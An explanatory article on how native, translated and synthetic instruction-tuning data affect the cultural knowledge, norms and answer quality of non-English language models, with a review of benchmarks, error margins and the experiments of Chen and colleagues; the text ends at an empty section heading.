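# How post-training affects the cultural relevance of non-English language models

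## Instruction tuning and what it might teach about a culture

A language model is a program that predicts text, one word or part of a word at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. The core of post-training is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of requests and good answers. The best-known collections of these pairs are in English, so several teams building models for speakers of languages such as Danish, Thai or Arabic have asked native speakers to write new pairs from scratch. This is slow and expensive, but the teams hope it will produce a model that suits the local culture as well as the language.

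A work e-mail shows how far apart those two can be. If someone in Norway asks a model to draft a message to a contact at another company, a good draft is short. *Sending rude emails without even realising* (Kittilsen, 2022) describes linguist Kristin Rygg's study of more than 900 e-mails from fourteen Norwegians in administrative jobs. Most got straight to the point, and a familiar opening is "hei" plus the recipient's first name. In Japan that draft would seem abrupt. According to Dwivedi's *Japanese Business Etiquette*, a guide for foreign workers, a message to an outside contact there begins with a set greeting, then gives the sender's company and name, and only then states its purpose. These are tendencies. Rygg's informants disagreed about how to sign off, and Dwivedi writes from personal experience.

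A model can write faultless Norwegian and still open an e-mail inappropriately, for instance with a translation of "I hope this email finds you well". In *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus*, Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues (2025) found a direct translation of that kind of opener in an otherwise fluent Polish e-mail in the style of GPT-4. This is an example of negative transfer, in which habits of a dominant language or culture appear where they do not belong.

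Users leave some of these habits in when they write with AI drafts. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each write three e-mails to a supervisor in their own language: one unaided, one with a direct AI draft on offer, and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. The finished e-mails moved towards the style of the draft, and moved further when the draft clashed with the writer's own culture. The researchers chose drafts with the greatest possible contrast, so the everyday effect is probably smaller. In an 81-person international survey in *The Culture Funnel* (2026), e-mail or message writing was one of the three areas where respondents most wanted better cultural awareness, along with creative writing and translation.

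### The training pipeline

Training starts with text prediction on an enormous body of text, cut into words and parts of words called tokens. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but hasn't yet been trained to answer requests. If the base model's training data contained little text in the target language, a team may add continued pre-training, which is more text prediction on a large body of text in that language. Instruction tuning comes next (papers often call it supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Preference tuning comes last, and trains the model to favour the better of two or more answers to the same request, using methods such as DPO or ORPO. Developers often do much of their safety training at this stage.

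The Polish project PLLuM, funded by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, went through all of these stages. According to Pęzik and colleagues, the team continued pre-training existing base models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, on about 150 billion tokens. They then trained the models on about 77,600 instructions, followed by more than 40,000 hand-annotated preference examples. A good score on Polish culture could therefore come from any stage, and an experiment that measures the effect of the instructions has to keep everything else the same. That is harder when a team starts from a vendor's instruct model, the ready-made assistant that the maker of a base model releases, because it has already been trained on the vendor's own instruction and preference data, which are usually secret.

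### What the loss can teach

Instruction tuning works by lowering a number called the loss. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, give the usual form. Let $I$ be the request, $\mathcal{T}(I)$ the request set in a fixed template, $Y = y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the answer, and $\theta$ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Then

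$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(Y \mid \mathcal{T}(I);\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, \mathcal{T}(I);\theta)$$

The loss is the negative log-probability of the answer given the request, summed over the answer tokens only. This trains the model to answer requests but not to write them.

Suppose a training example asks for a Norwegian work e-mail and the reference answer begins with "Hei". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.05, the token adds about 3.0 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, it would add only about 0.7. Each training step adjusts the weights to raise such probabilities. Training most often reinforces patterns that recur across thousands of records, such as answering the question and then stopping, writing in full sentences, or opening an e-mail with "Hei", so the model learns format and style quickly.

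Facts are also strings of tokens, though, and the same loss formula applies to them. If a record contains a question about the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia, the loss falls as "Salvador" becomes more probable. But if a fact appears in only one record, training shifts the model toward it only once per pass through the data.

Facts do go in this way, slowly and at a price. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted trivia questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S base model could already answer them, then tuned the model on different mixtures. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them its accuracy on other questions fell. A straight line fitted the results well:

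$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that type the model has learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, but only because the model had learned few of the new facts by then.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on smaller open models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model learned the question-and-answer format in the first one or two passes through the data. Accuracy on known facts that were absent from the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such drop when the researchers left the unknown facts out. Adding a term to the loss that keeps the model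 close to its own earlier outputs cut the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the unknown facts almost as well.

This is a problem for teaching a culture through instructions, because a native speaker who describes a local festival may well be supplying facts that the base model lacks, and models learn such examples worst in ordinary instruction tuning. The problem may be smaller in practice, though. Both experiments used short, isolated facts, whereas a set of instructions about one country repeatedly mentions the same holidays, foods and institutions. A team can also add the facts beforehand through continued pre-training, which *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists among the known remedies.

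### Where the instructions come from

The experiments compare four kinds of instruction data. The records below are invented, and each stands for a record in Norwegian.

| Kind | Origin | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | A speaker of the language writes both parts from scratch | What should I bring to the dugnad on Saturday? | Work gloves and a rake. There is usually coffee. |
| Translated | A machine or a person carries both parts over from another language, usually English | What do families eat at Thanksgiving? | Roast turkey, stuffing and pumpkin pie. |
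| Localised | Somebody translates the record and also adapts its content | What do families eat on Christmas Eve? | Often roast pork belly, or dried and salted lamb ribs in the west. |
| Synthetic | Another language model writes the request, the answer or both | Write an e-mail to Kari asking for a meeting. | Hei Kari, I hope this email finds you well... |

A dugnad is a session of unpaid communal work, and an American author would probably not think to ask about one. The translated record is true and would read well in good Norwegian, but it is about the wrong country. Chen and colleagues also point to translationese, the unnatural style that translation leaves behind, and to tasks that make little sense once a machine has translated them, such as correcting English grammar. The synthetic record passes on any tendencies of the model that wrote it.

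Teams translate instruction data because there is often too little other data to use. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes models for Wolof, a West African language with little native digital text. The developers translated public instruction sets with Google Translate, had native speakers assess the quality, and added native and bilingual material to offset the translated text.

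In *CULTUREMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and found that the makers of cultural datasets rarely rely on a single method. PLLuM also combined several methods. Instructions from human annotators made up 49% of its training set, including several thousand records that the annotators adapted from existing open datasets. Another 44% was converted automatically from older language resources, such as collections of labelled text, and 7% was synthetic.

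The main early attempt to gather native instructions in many languages at once is the Aya Dataset, which a volunteer community around the company Cohere built over a year. Earlier multilingual sets had mostly come from templates or machine translation. According to Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up, and the result was 204,114 pairs in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of these from scratch. The remainder are edited versions of existing pairs: 43,641 started out as other volunteers' contributions, and about 21,600 came from translated, templated or older multilingual data. (The similarly named Aya Collection, with 513 million pairs, consists mostly of templated and translated material.)

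Aya's coverage varies widely by language. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. The median language had fifteen contributors, but Zulu and Sindhi had only one each, so a model tuned on those parts learns one person's idea of a good answer. A native author also doesn't guarantee local content. In the paper's sample records, an Igbo speaker asks how the Igbo celebrate the new yam festival and a Malay speaker asks what nasi lemak is, but a Tamil speaker asks what artificial intelligence is, a question with native wording but no local content.

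### Knowledge, norms and quality

"Culturally relevant" can mean at least three things, and a model may improve in one without the others.

Cultural knowledge consists of facts about a community's history, places, customs, arts and institutions. Local norms are its rules of conduct and expression, such as how a letter should open. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly list cultural knowledge separately from "sociolinguistic competence", the ability to use language as a given culture expects. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024), an earlier survey, puts knowledge and values in one branch of its classification and language variation and social interaction in two others. Answer quality is how correct, complete, fluent and useful an answer is to a native speaker. A model might name every Norwegian prime minister since the war but write letters that read as if translated from American English,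 or it might explain a local custom fluently but incorrectly.

A model may also have cultural knowledge that it doesn't use. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compares questions in English that name the culture with questions in the local language that don't. Models often did better when the culture was named, which suggests that they knew the local facts but did not always use them when the language of the question was the only cue. Training that closed this gap would raise a model's score on cultural questions without teaching it new facts.

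### Two rival expectations

The argument that instruction data need not come from native authors rests on the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. The researchers tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples, taking 750 from community websites and writing most of the others themselves. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they preferred it to a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 synthetic examples. If the hypothesis holds, it should matter little for cultural knowledge whether a Norwegian or a translation engine produced the examples. But the study tested general helpfulness, mostly with material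 from English-language websites, so applying its findings to Norwegian history is an extrapolation.

Critics have objected that on many tasks performance keeps rising well beyond a few examples, and that the hypothesis never said what counts as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer with a definition. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they ask for the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target with the model's help:

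$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The hypothesis is that this length is small for many hard tasks. In the experiments, 4,358 bits, roughly half a kilobyte, were enough to bring a 32-billion-weight base model to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. The tasks were mathematics, English-French translation and following instructions, so this work did not test culture either. Still, the definition helps to sort cultural material. "Open with *hei* and the first name" is a very short program, while several thousand local facts that the base model never read need a long one, which no choice of examples will shorten much.

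The opposing view is that native instructions carry knowledge and norms that translation cannot supply. Chen and colleagues take this as their working hypothesis, and Pęzik and colleagues argue from experience that handwritten instructions matter most for forms of writing specific to a language and culture. Some support comes from pre-training. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compares four models that differ only in their Norwegian pre-training text. Throughout training, the two models trained on native text did better on Norwegian idioms and quiz questions about Norway than the two trained on translations. The models trained on translations did better at later stages on Norwegian versions of two general reasoning tests. Translation therefore leaves out some local knowledge, but these results don't show that a few thousand native instructions can supply what was missing from billions of tokens of pre-training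 text.

The two views are closer on norms than they seem, and disagree mainly about knowledge. If tuning mainly teaches form, then a model trained on e-mails with English-style openings will learn to write them that way, so the origin of the records matters a good deal for how a model writes. On knowledge, a middle position is possible: native instructions add few facts but make a model better at recalling the local facts it already has. A higher score on a cultural quiz could reflect either better recall or new learning. To distinguish them, a researcher has to know what the base model could already answer.

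## How cultural relevance is measured

Most tests of cultural relevance measure knowledge. The survey by Chakraborty and colleagues covers 320 papers that introduce cultural datasets, more than 100 of which concern cultural knowledge. Of the papers that propose new evaluation methods, 94% address only one cultural ability. To learn how native instructions affected a model's knowledge, its grasp of norms and the quality of its answers, a team therefore usually has to combine several tests.

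### Multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice test measures the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, usually from four options. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) gathered 197,243 such questions in 44 languages from local school exams, professional licences and driving tests. The questions contain no translationese, because local authors wrote them for local candidates, but many have nothing to do with culture. The researchers labelled 34.4% as having the same answer everywhere (mathematics, for example), 18.8% as concerning local laws and procedures, and 16.4% as concerning history, language or social norms. The other 30.4% may need some regional context. A model could therefore score better on the full set by improving at physics, without knowing more about any culture. The smaller set used to compare models limits this problem by including at most 50 science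 and mathematics questions out of 550 per language.

The researchers labelled whole exams, which is crude. For the successor, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, had GPT-5.5 label more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages one by one. It sorted them into four types:

- region-agnostic: the answer is the same everywhere, as in physics
- region-conditional: the answer depends on the country, as with speed limits
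- region-anchored: a well-documented fact about a place, such as a capital city
- region-embedded: a fact found mainly in local sources, such as the name of a folk instrument

In a check on 100 questions, the labels matched those of human annotators roughly 75% to 80% of the time. Every model did worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, by 14.5 points on average for the four frontier models. If native authors supply knowledge that translated data lacks, the effect is most likely to appear on the region-embedded questions.

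Multiple-choice scores also depend on how well a model handles the format. In the 2024 INCLUDE tests, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 70.6% when the prompt included five solved examples and 60.6% when it had no examples and told the model to think step by step. Most instruction-tuned models did no better than their base versions, and one did about 15 points worse. Romanou and colleagues suggest that mostly English post-training may have weakened the models' other languages. Instruction tuning of any origin may also raise a score simply by teaching a model to reply with a letter.

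*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of customs with 1,696 English-language questions about 45 countries and regions. One question is what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). Five people from the region answered each question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which at least four agreed. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6%, close to the human score of 92.4%. When the researchers split each question into four true-or-false statements and gave credit only for judging all four correctly, o1's score fell to 61.4%, while the human score stayed the same.

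Guessing explains part of that fall, since a random guesser gets 25% on the four-option version and about 6% on the other. But the four-option version also contains clues to the answer. A program that never saw the question and chose the option closest in meaning to the country's name, such as chopsticks for China, scored 40.4%. Training a model on instructions full of Norwegian words could strengthen associations like these without teaching it much about Norwegian customs.

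### Answers in the model's own words

To build *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions about daily life, such as which snacks preschool children commonly eat. Five people in each place answered each question. In the version without answer options, a program marks a model's answer correct if it matches any of the local answers, after removing accents and reducing words to their basic forms. The program still rejects some correct answers because of their wording, and it works poorly on long ones. The Polish PLCC test also checks free answers for required words.

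Word matching can check whether an answer contains a fact, but not whether a native speaker would phrase it that way. Reviewers read GPT-4 answers that a word-matching program had marked wrong without distinguishing between kinds of error. They found that 18% of those about North Korea used words heard only in South Korea, and they judged 48% of those about Ethiopia stereotypical.

An LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, is more flexible. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to mark short answers to questions about everyday situations. The judge received the correct answer along with the question, so it mainly had to decide whether two answers agreed, which requires little knowledge of the culture.

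A work e-mail has no single correct version, so an LLM judge must apply its own standard of what is appropriate. If that standard comes mostly from English text, the judge may reward the habits that native instructions are meant to remove. LLM judges agree only weakly with Thai annotators, which suggests that this problem occurs in practice.

Native speakers can read the whole answer and accept or reject it, which is how the Danish acceptance rates were measured. This is the most direct way to catch a wrong tone or an odd greeting. It is also slow, and a rejection alone doesn't show whether the problem was a false fact, stiff phrasing or excessive length, so the team has to record reasons to find out what changed in the model. It should also hide which model wrote which answer, since people who know that one model had native training data may judge its answers more leniently.

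### Tests that began in English

Developers often test models in other languages with translations of MMLU, an English benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators found that 28% required knowledge of a culture, region or dialect. Of the culture labels they assigned, 86.5% were Western, and about three-quarters of those referred to the United States.

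A translated test can hide what native data adds. If Danish instructions taught a model a good deal of Danish history, its score on questions about American voters would hardly change, even with the questions written in perfect Danish. Translated instructions with American content might raise the score more.

*Global MMLU* covers 42 languages and lets developers score culture-sensitive questions, which require cultural knowledge, separately from culture-neutral ones, which don't. On the main set, models did better on the sensitive questions. Singh and colleagues think this is because most of those questions come from the humanities and social sciences, where models are strong, while the neutral ones include more medicine and science. On a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language, models did worse on the sensitive questions, and their scores on those questions varied more between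 languages. The raw gap between sensitive and neutral scores is therefore not very informative, because it can change sign depending on which questions are selected.

The ranking of models changed too. When only neutral questions counted, the 14 models moved a total of 3.7 places per language, on average, from their ranking on all the annotated questions. When only sensitive questions counted, they moved 7.3 places. Some of this difference is expected. Neutral questions make up 72% of the full sample, so their ranking should be similar to the full one, and the sensitive set has only about 800 questions, which makes its ranking noisier. Still, a model that leads on a translated test may not lead on its culturally sensitive questions, which are themselves mostly about the West.

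Translation can also distort the prompts used in a test. Enomoto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Fair Comparison without Translationese*, gave three open multilingual models tasks originally created in the target languages and varied only the instructions in the prompt. On a task that involved replacing a word with a simpler synonym, Mistral NeMo scored 52.8% with instructions polished by native speakers, 48.7% with English ones and 46.1% with machine translations of the English. The order was the same for the other two models. Comparing only English and machine-translated prompts would have suggested that English works better for this task, although it did work better for reading comprehension. The experiment did not vary training data, but a badly translated test could similarly hide the benefit of native training data.

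*CulturALL* contains 2,610 questions on cultural material, set in everyday situations and written in 14 languages. The best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, answered 44.48% correctly in the original languages and 36.40% in English translation. Lin and colleagues suspect that the original language carries cultural context that translation weakens. This is plausible because the question writers avoided explicit hints, so models had to infer the setting from clues such as vocabulary and idiom.

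This comparison warrants caution because the researchers ran it on only one system and included no culture-neutral questions to show how much harm the translation itself did. Some of the original prompts were also not strictly native, because they began as Chinese social media posts that GPT-4o translated into the local language and turned into draft questions. The annotators for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were Chinese nationals who had studied those languages for years.

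The result also doesn't hold for every model. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, all four frontier models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English, but 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. Developers of local models usually start from open-weight models, so a test in English may overstate what a local model can do for its actual users.

### Isolating a cultural effect

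Suppose a team trains one copy of a base model on native instructions and another on the same number of translated ones. The native version scores higher on a cultural test. This may be because its authors supplied cultural content, but it may also be because cleaner language made the model better at everything. To separate the two, the team needs a second test with general questions. It then takes the gain on cultural questions and subtracts the gain on general ones:

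$$E = (C_{\text{native}} - C_{\text{translated}}) - (G_{\text{native}} - G_{\text{translated}})$$

Here $C$ is the score on cultural questions, $G$ is the score on general questions, and $E$ is the effect specific to culture. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Translated instructions | Native instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural questions | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| General questions | 64% | 69% | 5 points |

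The gain is 8 points on the cultural test and 5 points on questions unrelated to the culture, so the gain specific to the culture is $E = 8 - 5 = 3$ points.

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the language of the question. They take the questions a model answers correctly in English and measure the percentage it gets wrong in the original language. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is 57.5% on regional questions and 54.2% on region-agnostic ones. Only 3.3 points are specific to regional content, so the model's main problem is the language. The largest such difference across all 24 models was 5.8 points.

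The subtraction works only if better language ability would help equally on both sets of questions, so the sets should match in format, difficulty and origin. Comparing native cultural questions with translated general ones brings back the bias that the subtraction was meant to remove. A general test on which the model already scores 97% is also unsuitable because it leaves little room for improvement. $E$ can't distinguish learning new facts from better recall of known ones, so the team still has to test the base model.

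### Margins of error

A test contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked, so part of any score is luck. For a score $p$ (as a fraction) on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 60% on 600 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 600} = 0.02$, or 2 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 4 points either way. The model's score on an unlimited supply of similar questions could plausibly be from 56% to 64%.

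For a small language, the margin of error can make a whole ranking meaningless. The best model on the Oromo questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* scored 27%, while guessing would score 25%. With 993 questions, the margin of error is nearly 3 points, so even the best model may have been guessing.

The difference of gains is noisier still, because it combines four scores. If each score in the invented example came from its own separate set of 600 questions, the margin on the 3-point effect would be nearly 8 points. Giving both models the same questions helps, since the luck of the draw then affects both. What matters is how many questions only one of the two models gets right. Let $b$ be the number that only the native version answers correctly and $c$ the number that only the translated version does. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

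$$\text{SE}_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose $b = 90$ and $c = 42$ on the cultural questions, and $b = 75$ and $c = 45$ on the general ones. These invented counts produce the same gains of 8 and 5 points, each with a standard error of just under 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the gains is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 2.6 points. The cultural effect is therefore 3 points with a margin of error of about 5, so the team still can't rule out zero. To bring the margin down to 3 points, it would need roughly 1,750 questions of each kind, more than many single-country tests contain.

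Besides accounting for the choice of questions, a careful team would repeat the training, because two runs on identical data can give slightly different models.

### Disagreement and shared languages

People within a culture often disagree about it. On *BLEnD*, the most popular answer to a question got an average of 3.16 votes out of 5. The scoring accepts any answer that one of the annotators gave, so a model can get full marks for a minority habit. *CulturalBench*, by contrast, started with more than 3,000 questions and removed almost half of them under the four-out-of-five rule. This rule is good for reliability, but it limits the benchmark to the parts of each culture that people agree on.

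Questions with several right answers are especially hard for models. *CulturalBench* has 142 of these, including one about the utensils Chinese people usually use, where a spoon can be as correct as chopsticks. On the true-or-false version, models averaged 20.9% on these questions and 49.6% on questions with one right answer. The gap for people was only 6.1 points. Exams have a related problem, because the answer key may be one authority's view of a disputed event. Romanou and colleagues warn that *INCLUDE-2.0* contains such questions, and that using it to train or select models could present contested views as settled.

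Countries that share a language can have different cultures, and a model may score differently on each. On *BLEnD*, GPT-4 scored almost 32 points higher for South Korea than for North Korea when tested in Korean, while the gap between Spain and Mexico was about 4 points. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, asking regional questions in Spanish rather than English helped more than average for Bolivia, Costa Rica and Cuba, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay.

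If a team's native Spanish instructions all come from writers in Madrid, the model may improve on Spanish holidays and school customs but learn nothing about Bolivia, or it may start giving Bolivians the Spanish answer. An average over all Spanish-language questions could show a gain in either case, so the team would have to score each country separately. By the formula above, a country with only 100 questions has a margin of error of almost 10 points.

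## Spanish, Russian and Chinese: native against translated instructions

Chen and colleagues compared native and translated instructions directly in April 2024. They used eight base models: Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, Gemma with 2 billion and 7 billion, and Qwen 1.5 in five sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. These models are small and old by current standards, and the results may not carry over to newer ones trained on far more text in each language.

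The researchers tuned each model on one language at a time, so that no other language could affect the result. The native instructions came from the Aya Dataset: 3,854 in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 3,944 in Chinese. For the translated sets, they took the same number of records from Aya's English part and translated them once with Google Translate and once with Command R, a language model made by Cohere. This produced three versions of each base model in each language. All were trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the base model's weights and adjusts only a small set of added weights.

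### Results by test

Three of the tests were written in the target language. CMMLU and C-Eval are Chinese exams covering many subjects, with some questions about China. The Russian part of TyDi QA consists of questions that native speakers wrote about articles they had been shown. The other tests were translated from English. XQuAD requires the model to find an answer in a passage, MGSM contains school mathematics problems, and MT-MMLU is a machine translation of the MMLU exam. The table gives averages over all eight base models and, where a test covers them, over the three languages.

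| Test | Native | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (Chinese) | 53.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| TyDi QA (Russian) | 28.3 | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| XQuAD, exact match | 25.1 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| MGSM | 23.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
| MT-MMLU | 42.2 | 41.5 | 41.6 |

On CMMLU, all eight models scored higher with native instructions than with either translated set. The gap was widest for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 65.3% with native instructions and 59.3% and 59.8% with translated ones. The C-Eval results, which the paper reports only in a chart, also favor native instructions. The Russian result is weaker, because native data beat Google's translations on all eight models but Command R's on only five. On mathematics and translated MMLU, native data had no consistent advantage.

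The largest gap is on XQuAD. This gap can't reflect local knowledge, because the passages came from English and contain the answers. Native instructions must have taught the models something else, perhaps to reply with just the few words the question calls for. But brevity isn't the whole explanation, because native data still scored higher on a looser measure that accepts any reply containing the right answer, with 45.4% against 32.9% and 37.5% for translated data.

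The researchers found no native test of general knowledge in Spanish. For that language the exam results therefore say nothing about local knowledge.

The lack of an advantage on MT-MMLU is more likely to come from the exam's English content than from errors in the machine translation. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a professional human translation of the same exam, the scores hardly changed. The largest Qwen, tuned on native Chinese data, got 61.3% on the machine version and 60.7% on the human one.

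Subtracting the gain on one exam from the gain on the other, as in the previous section, gives a rough estimate of the effect specific to Chinese content. Native instructions raised the average CMMLU score by 2.7 points over translated ones. They raised the score on the Chinese part of MT-MMLU by 1.5 points, so only 1.2 points are specific to the Chinese-made exam. This probably overstates the effect of Chinese content, because a translated exam may favour models trained on translations and many CMMLU questions have nothing to do with China.

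### Open questions and their judges

For longer answers, the researchers used 50 questions translated from English by people and 50 written in each target language. Two LLM judges, GPT-4-Turbo and Cohere's Command R+, scored every answer from 1 to 5, so a model's total for each set could range from 50 to 250. The scores are again averages over the eight models and three languages.

| Questions | Judge | Native | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
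|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | GPT-4-Turbo | 166 | 122 | 120 |
| Translated | Command R+ | 155 | 154 | 156 |
| Native | GPT-4-Turbo | 160 | 165 | 156 |
| Native | Command R+ | 159 | 160 | 160 |

Models tuned on native data led by more than 40 points in one row and by almost nothing in the others. A lead caused by local knowledge or natural phrasing should have appeared on the native questions, but it did not. On native Chinese questions judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the models tuned on native data scored lowest, with 167 points against 179 and 173.

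Chen and colleagues point out that nobody outside the two companies knows what the judges were trained on, and that the training data may include translated instructions. The judges were also prompted to look for depth and level of detail, so a version that had learned to answer briefly could lose points for answers a native speaker would find good. Neither idea explains why GPT-4-Turbo's scores showed a large difference only on translated questions. Without ratings from native speakers, these scores are weak evidence either way.

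### Round-trip translation

Translated instructions have two possible weaknesses. Their language may be faulty, and their content comes from somewhere else. To find out which matters more, the researchers made a third kind of data, in which the content was native but the language had been through a translator. For Chinese, the procedure was:

1. Take a native Chinese record, for example a question about what people eat at the Dragon Boat Festival.
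2. Translate the request and the answer into English.
3. Translate both back into Chinese.
4. Tune the base model on the result and compare it with a model tuned on records that began in English.

The record is still about the Dragon Boat Festival, but it has now picked up translation errors twice, whereas a record from the English set has picked them up only once. If faulty language were the main problem, the round-trip data should do worse than the English data. If the content mattered more, it should do better. The total gap splits accordingly:

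$$S_{\text{native}} - S_{\text{English}} = (S_{\text{native}} - S_{\text{round trip}}) + (S_{\text{round trip}} - S_{\text{English}})$$

Here $S$ is the test score after training on each set. The first bracket is the drop in score from translating the native records into another language and back, and the second is the drop from replacing their content with content from English.

On CMMLU, the paper's main comparison covers five of the models. Their average scores were:

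| Chinese instructions | Command R | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Native, never translated | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| Native, after a round trip | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| Translated from English | 56.5 | 56.2 |

The round trip lowered scores by about a point, and the change of content lowered them by roughly another 1.5 to 2.5. Round-trip data gave higher scores than English data in all ten comparisons, though sometimes by only a few tenths of a point. The full results include one exception: the smallest Qwen scored lower with round-trip data from Command R than with English data (41.0% against 41.6%).

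Round-trip data outperformed Google's translations in four of five comparisons on the Russian test, but outperformed Command R's in only two of five. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge probably does more harm than translation errors. Their Chinese results support the weaker claim that content matters more than language, but their Russian results are inconclusive.

### A lower learning rate

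The researchers also looked for ways to make translated data less harmful, such as cutting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$. They report that this can close the gap on structured tasks such as exams, but not on generative tasks, where the model composes text. The averages over all eight models support the claim about structured tasks but not the one about generative tasks.

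| Test | Learning rate | Native | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | $10^{-4}$ | 53.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| CMMLU | $10^{-6}$ | 53.4 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| TyDi QA | $10^{-4}$ | 28.3 | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| TyDi QA | $10^{-6}$ | 25.0 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| XQuAD, exact match | $10^{-4}$ | 25.1 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| XQuAD, exact match | $10^{-6}$ | 19.9 | 19.4 | 19.3 |

Chen and colleagues count XQuAD as a generative task, yet its gap shrinks from at least 7 points to about half a point at the lower rate. They give no results at the lower rate for open questions. For those, they tested a different remedy, training on eight languages at once with 241 examples of each. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers to translated questions, native data kept its lead for the larger Qwen models but lost it for Llama 2, where native data scored 122 and translated data scored 126 and 131.

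At the lower learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the three versions score almost the same, probably because such small steps leave a model close to where it started. The paper doesn't report scores for the untuned base models, so these scores are the nearest substitute. Compared with them, native instructions at the higher rate left the CMMLU score about the same, while translated instructions lowered it by about 2.5 points. The native data's advantage was that it did less damage, since it did not noticeably add to what the models knew about the exam's subjects.

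By contrast, native data at the higher rate raised scores on both TyDi QA and XQuAD by 3 to 5 points. Both tests compare short written answers with a reference, so a model can score higher by learning how to answer, without learning any facts. This fits the view that instruction tuning mostly teaches form.

### Other differences between the native and translated sets

"Content" in the round-trip experiment covers more than local knowledge. Aya's volunteers chose their own subjects, so the Chinese and English sets also differ in topic, answer length, type of task and their authors' habits. If the Chinese volunteers wrote more questions that resemble exam questions, their data would help on CMMLU even if it never mentioned China. Round-trip translation preserves all these differences, so the experiment can't separate their effects from those of local knowledge. A cleaner experiment would have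 Chinese speakers write their own versions of the English requests, or match the two sets by topic and length before training.

The Russian set's small size is also a problem. With batches of 64, its 423 examples give at most about 70 updates to the weights over ten passes, compared with more than 600 for Chinese. A few unusual records could shift the result, and the paper gives one score per setting, with no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance. The differences of 1 to 3 points on TyDi QA may therefore be noise.

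Chen and colleagues also argue that the benefit of native data grows as models improve. For each test, they measured the correlation between a model's native-data score and its gap:

$$\Delta S = S_{\text{native}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{\text{Command R}} + S_{\text{Google}})$$

The correlation was weak for TyDi QA and the Chinese exams, and very strong for XQuAD and the open questions. But both of the correlated quantities include $S_{\text{native}}$. If chance raises a model's native-data score, it also raises the gap, which produces some correlation even when the true benefit is constant. Larger scores also leave room for larger gaps. The correlation is therefore not good evidence that today's much stronger models would gain more from native instructions.

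### Rewriting translated instructions

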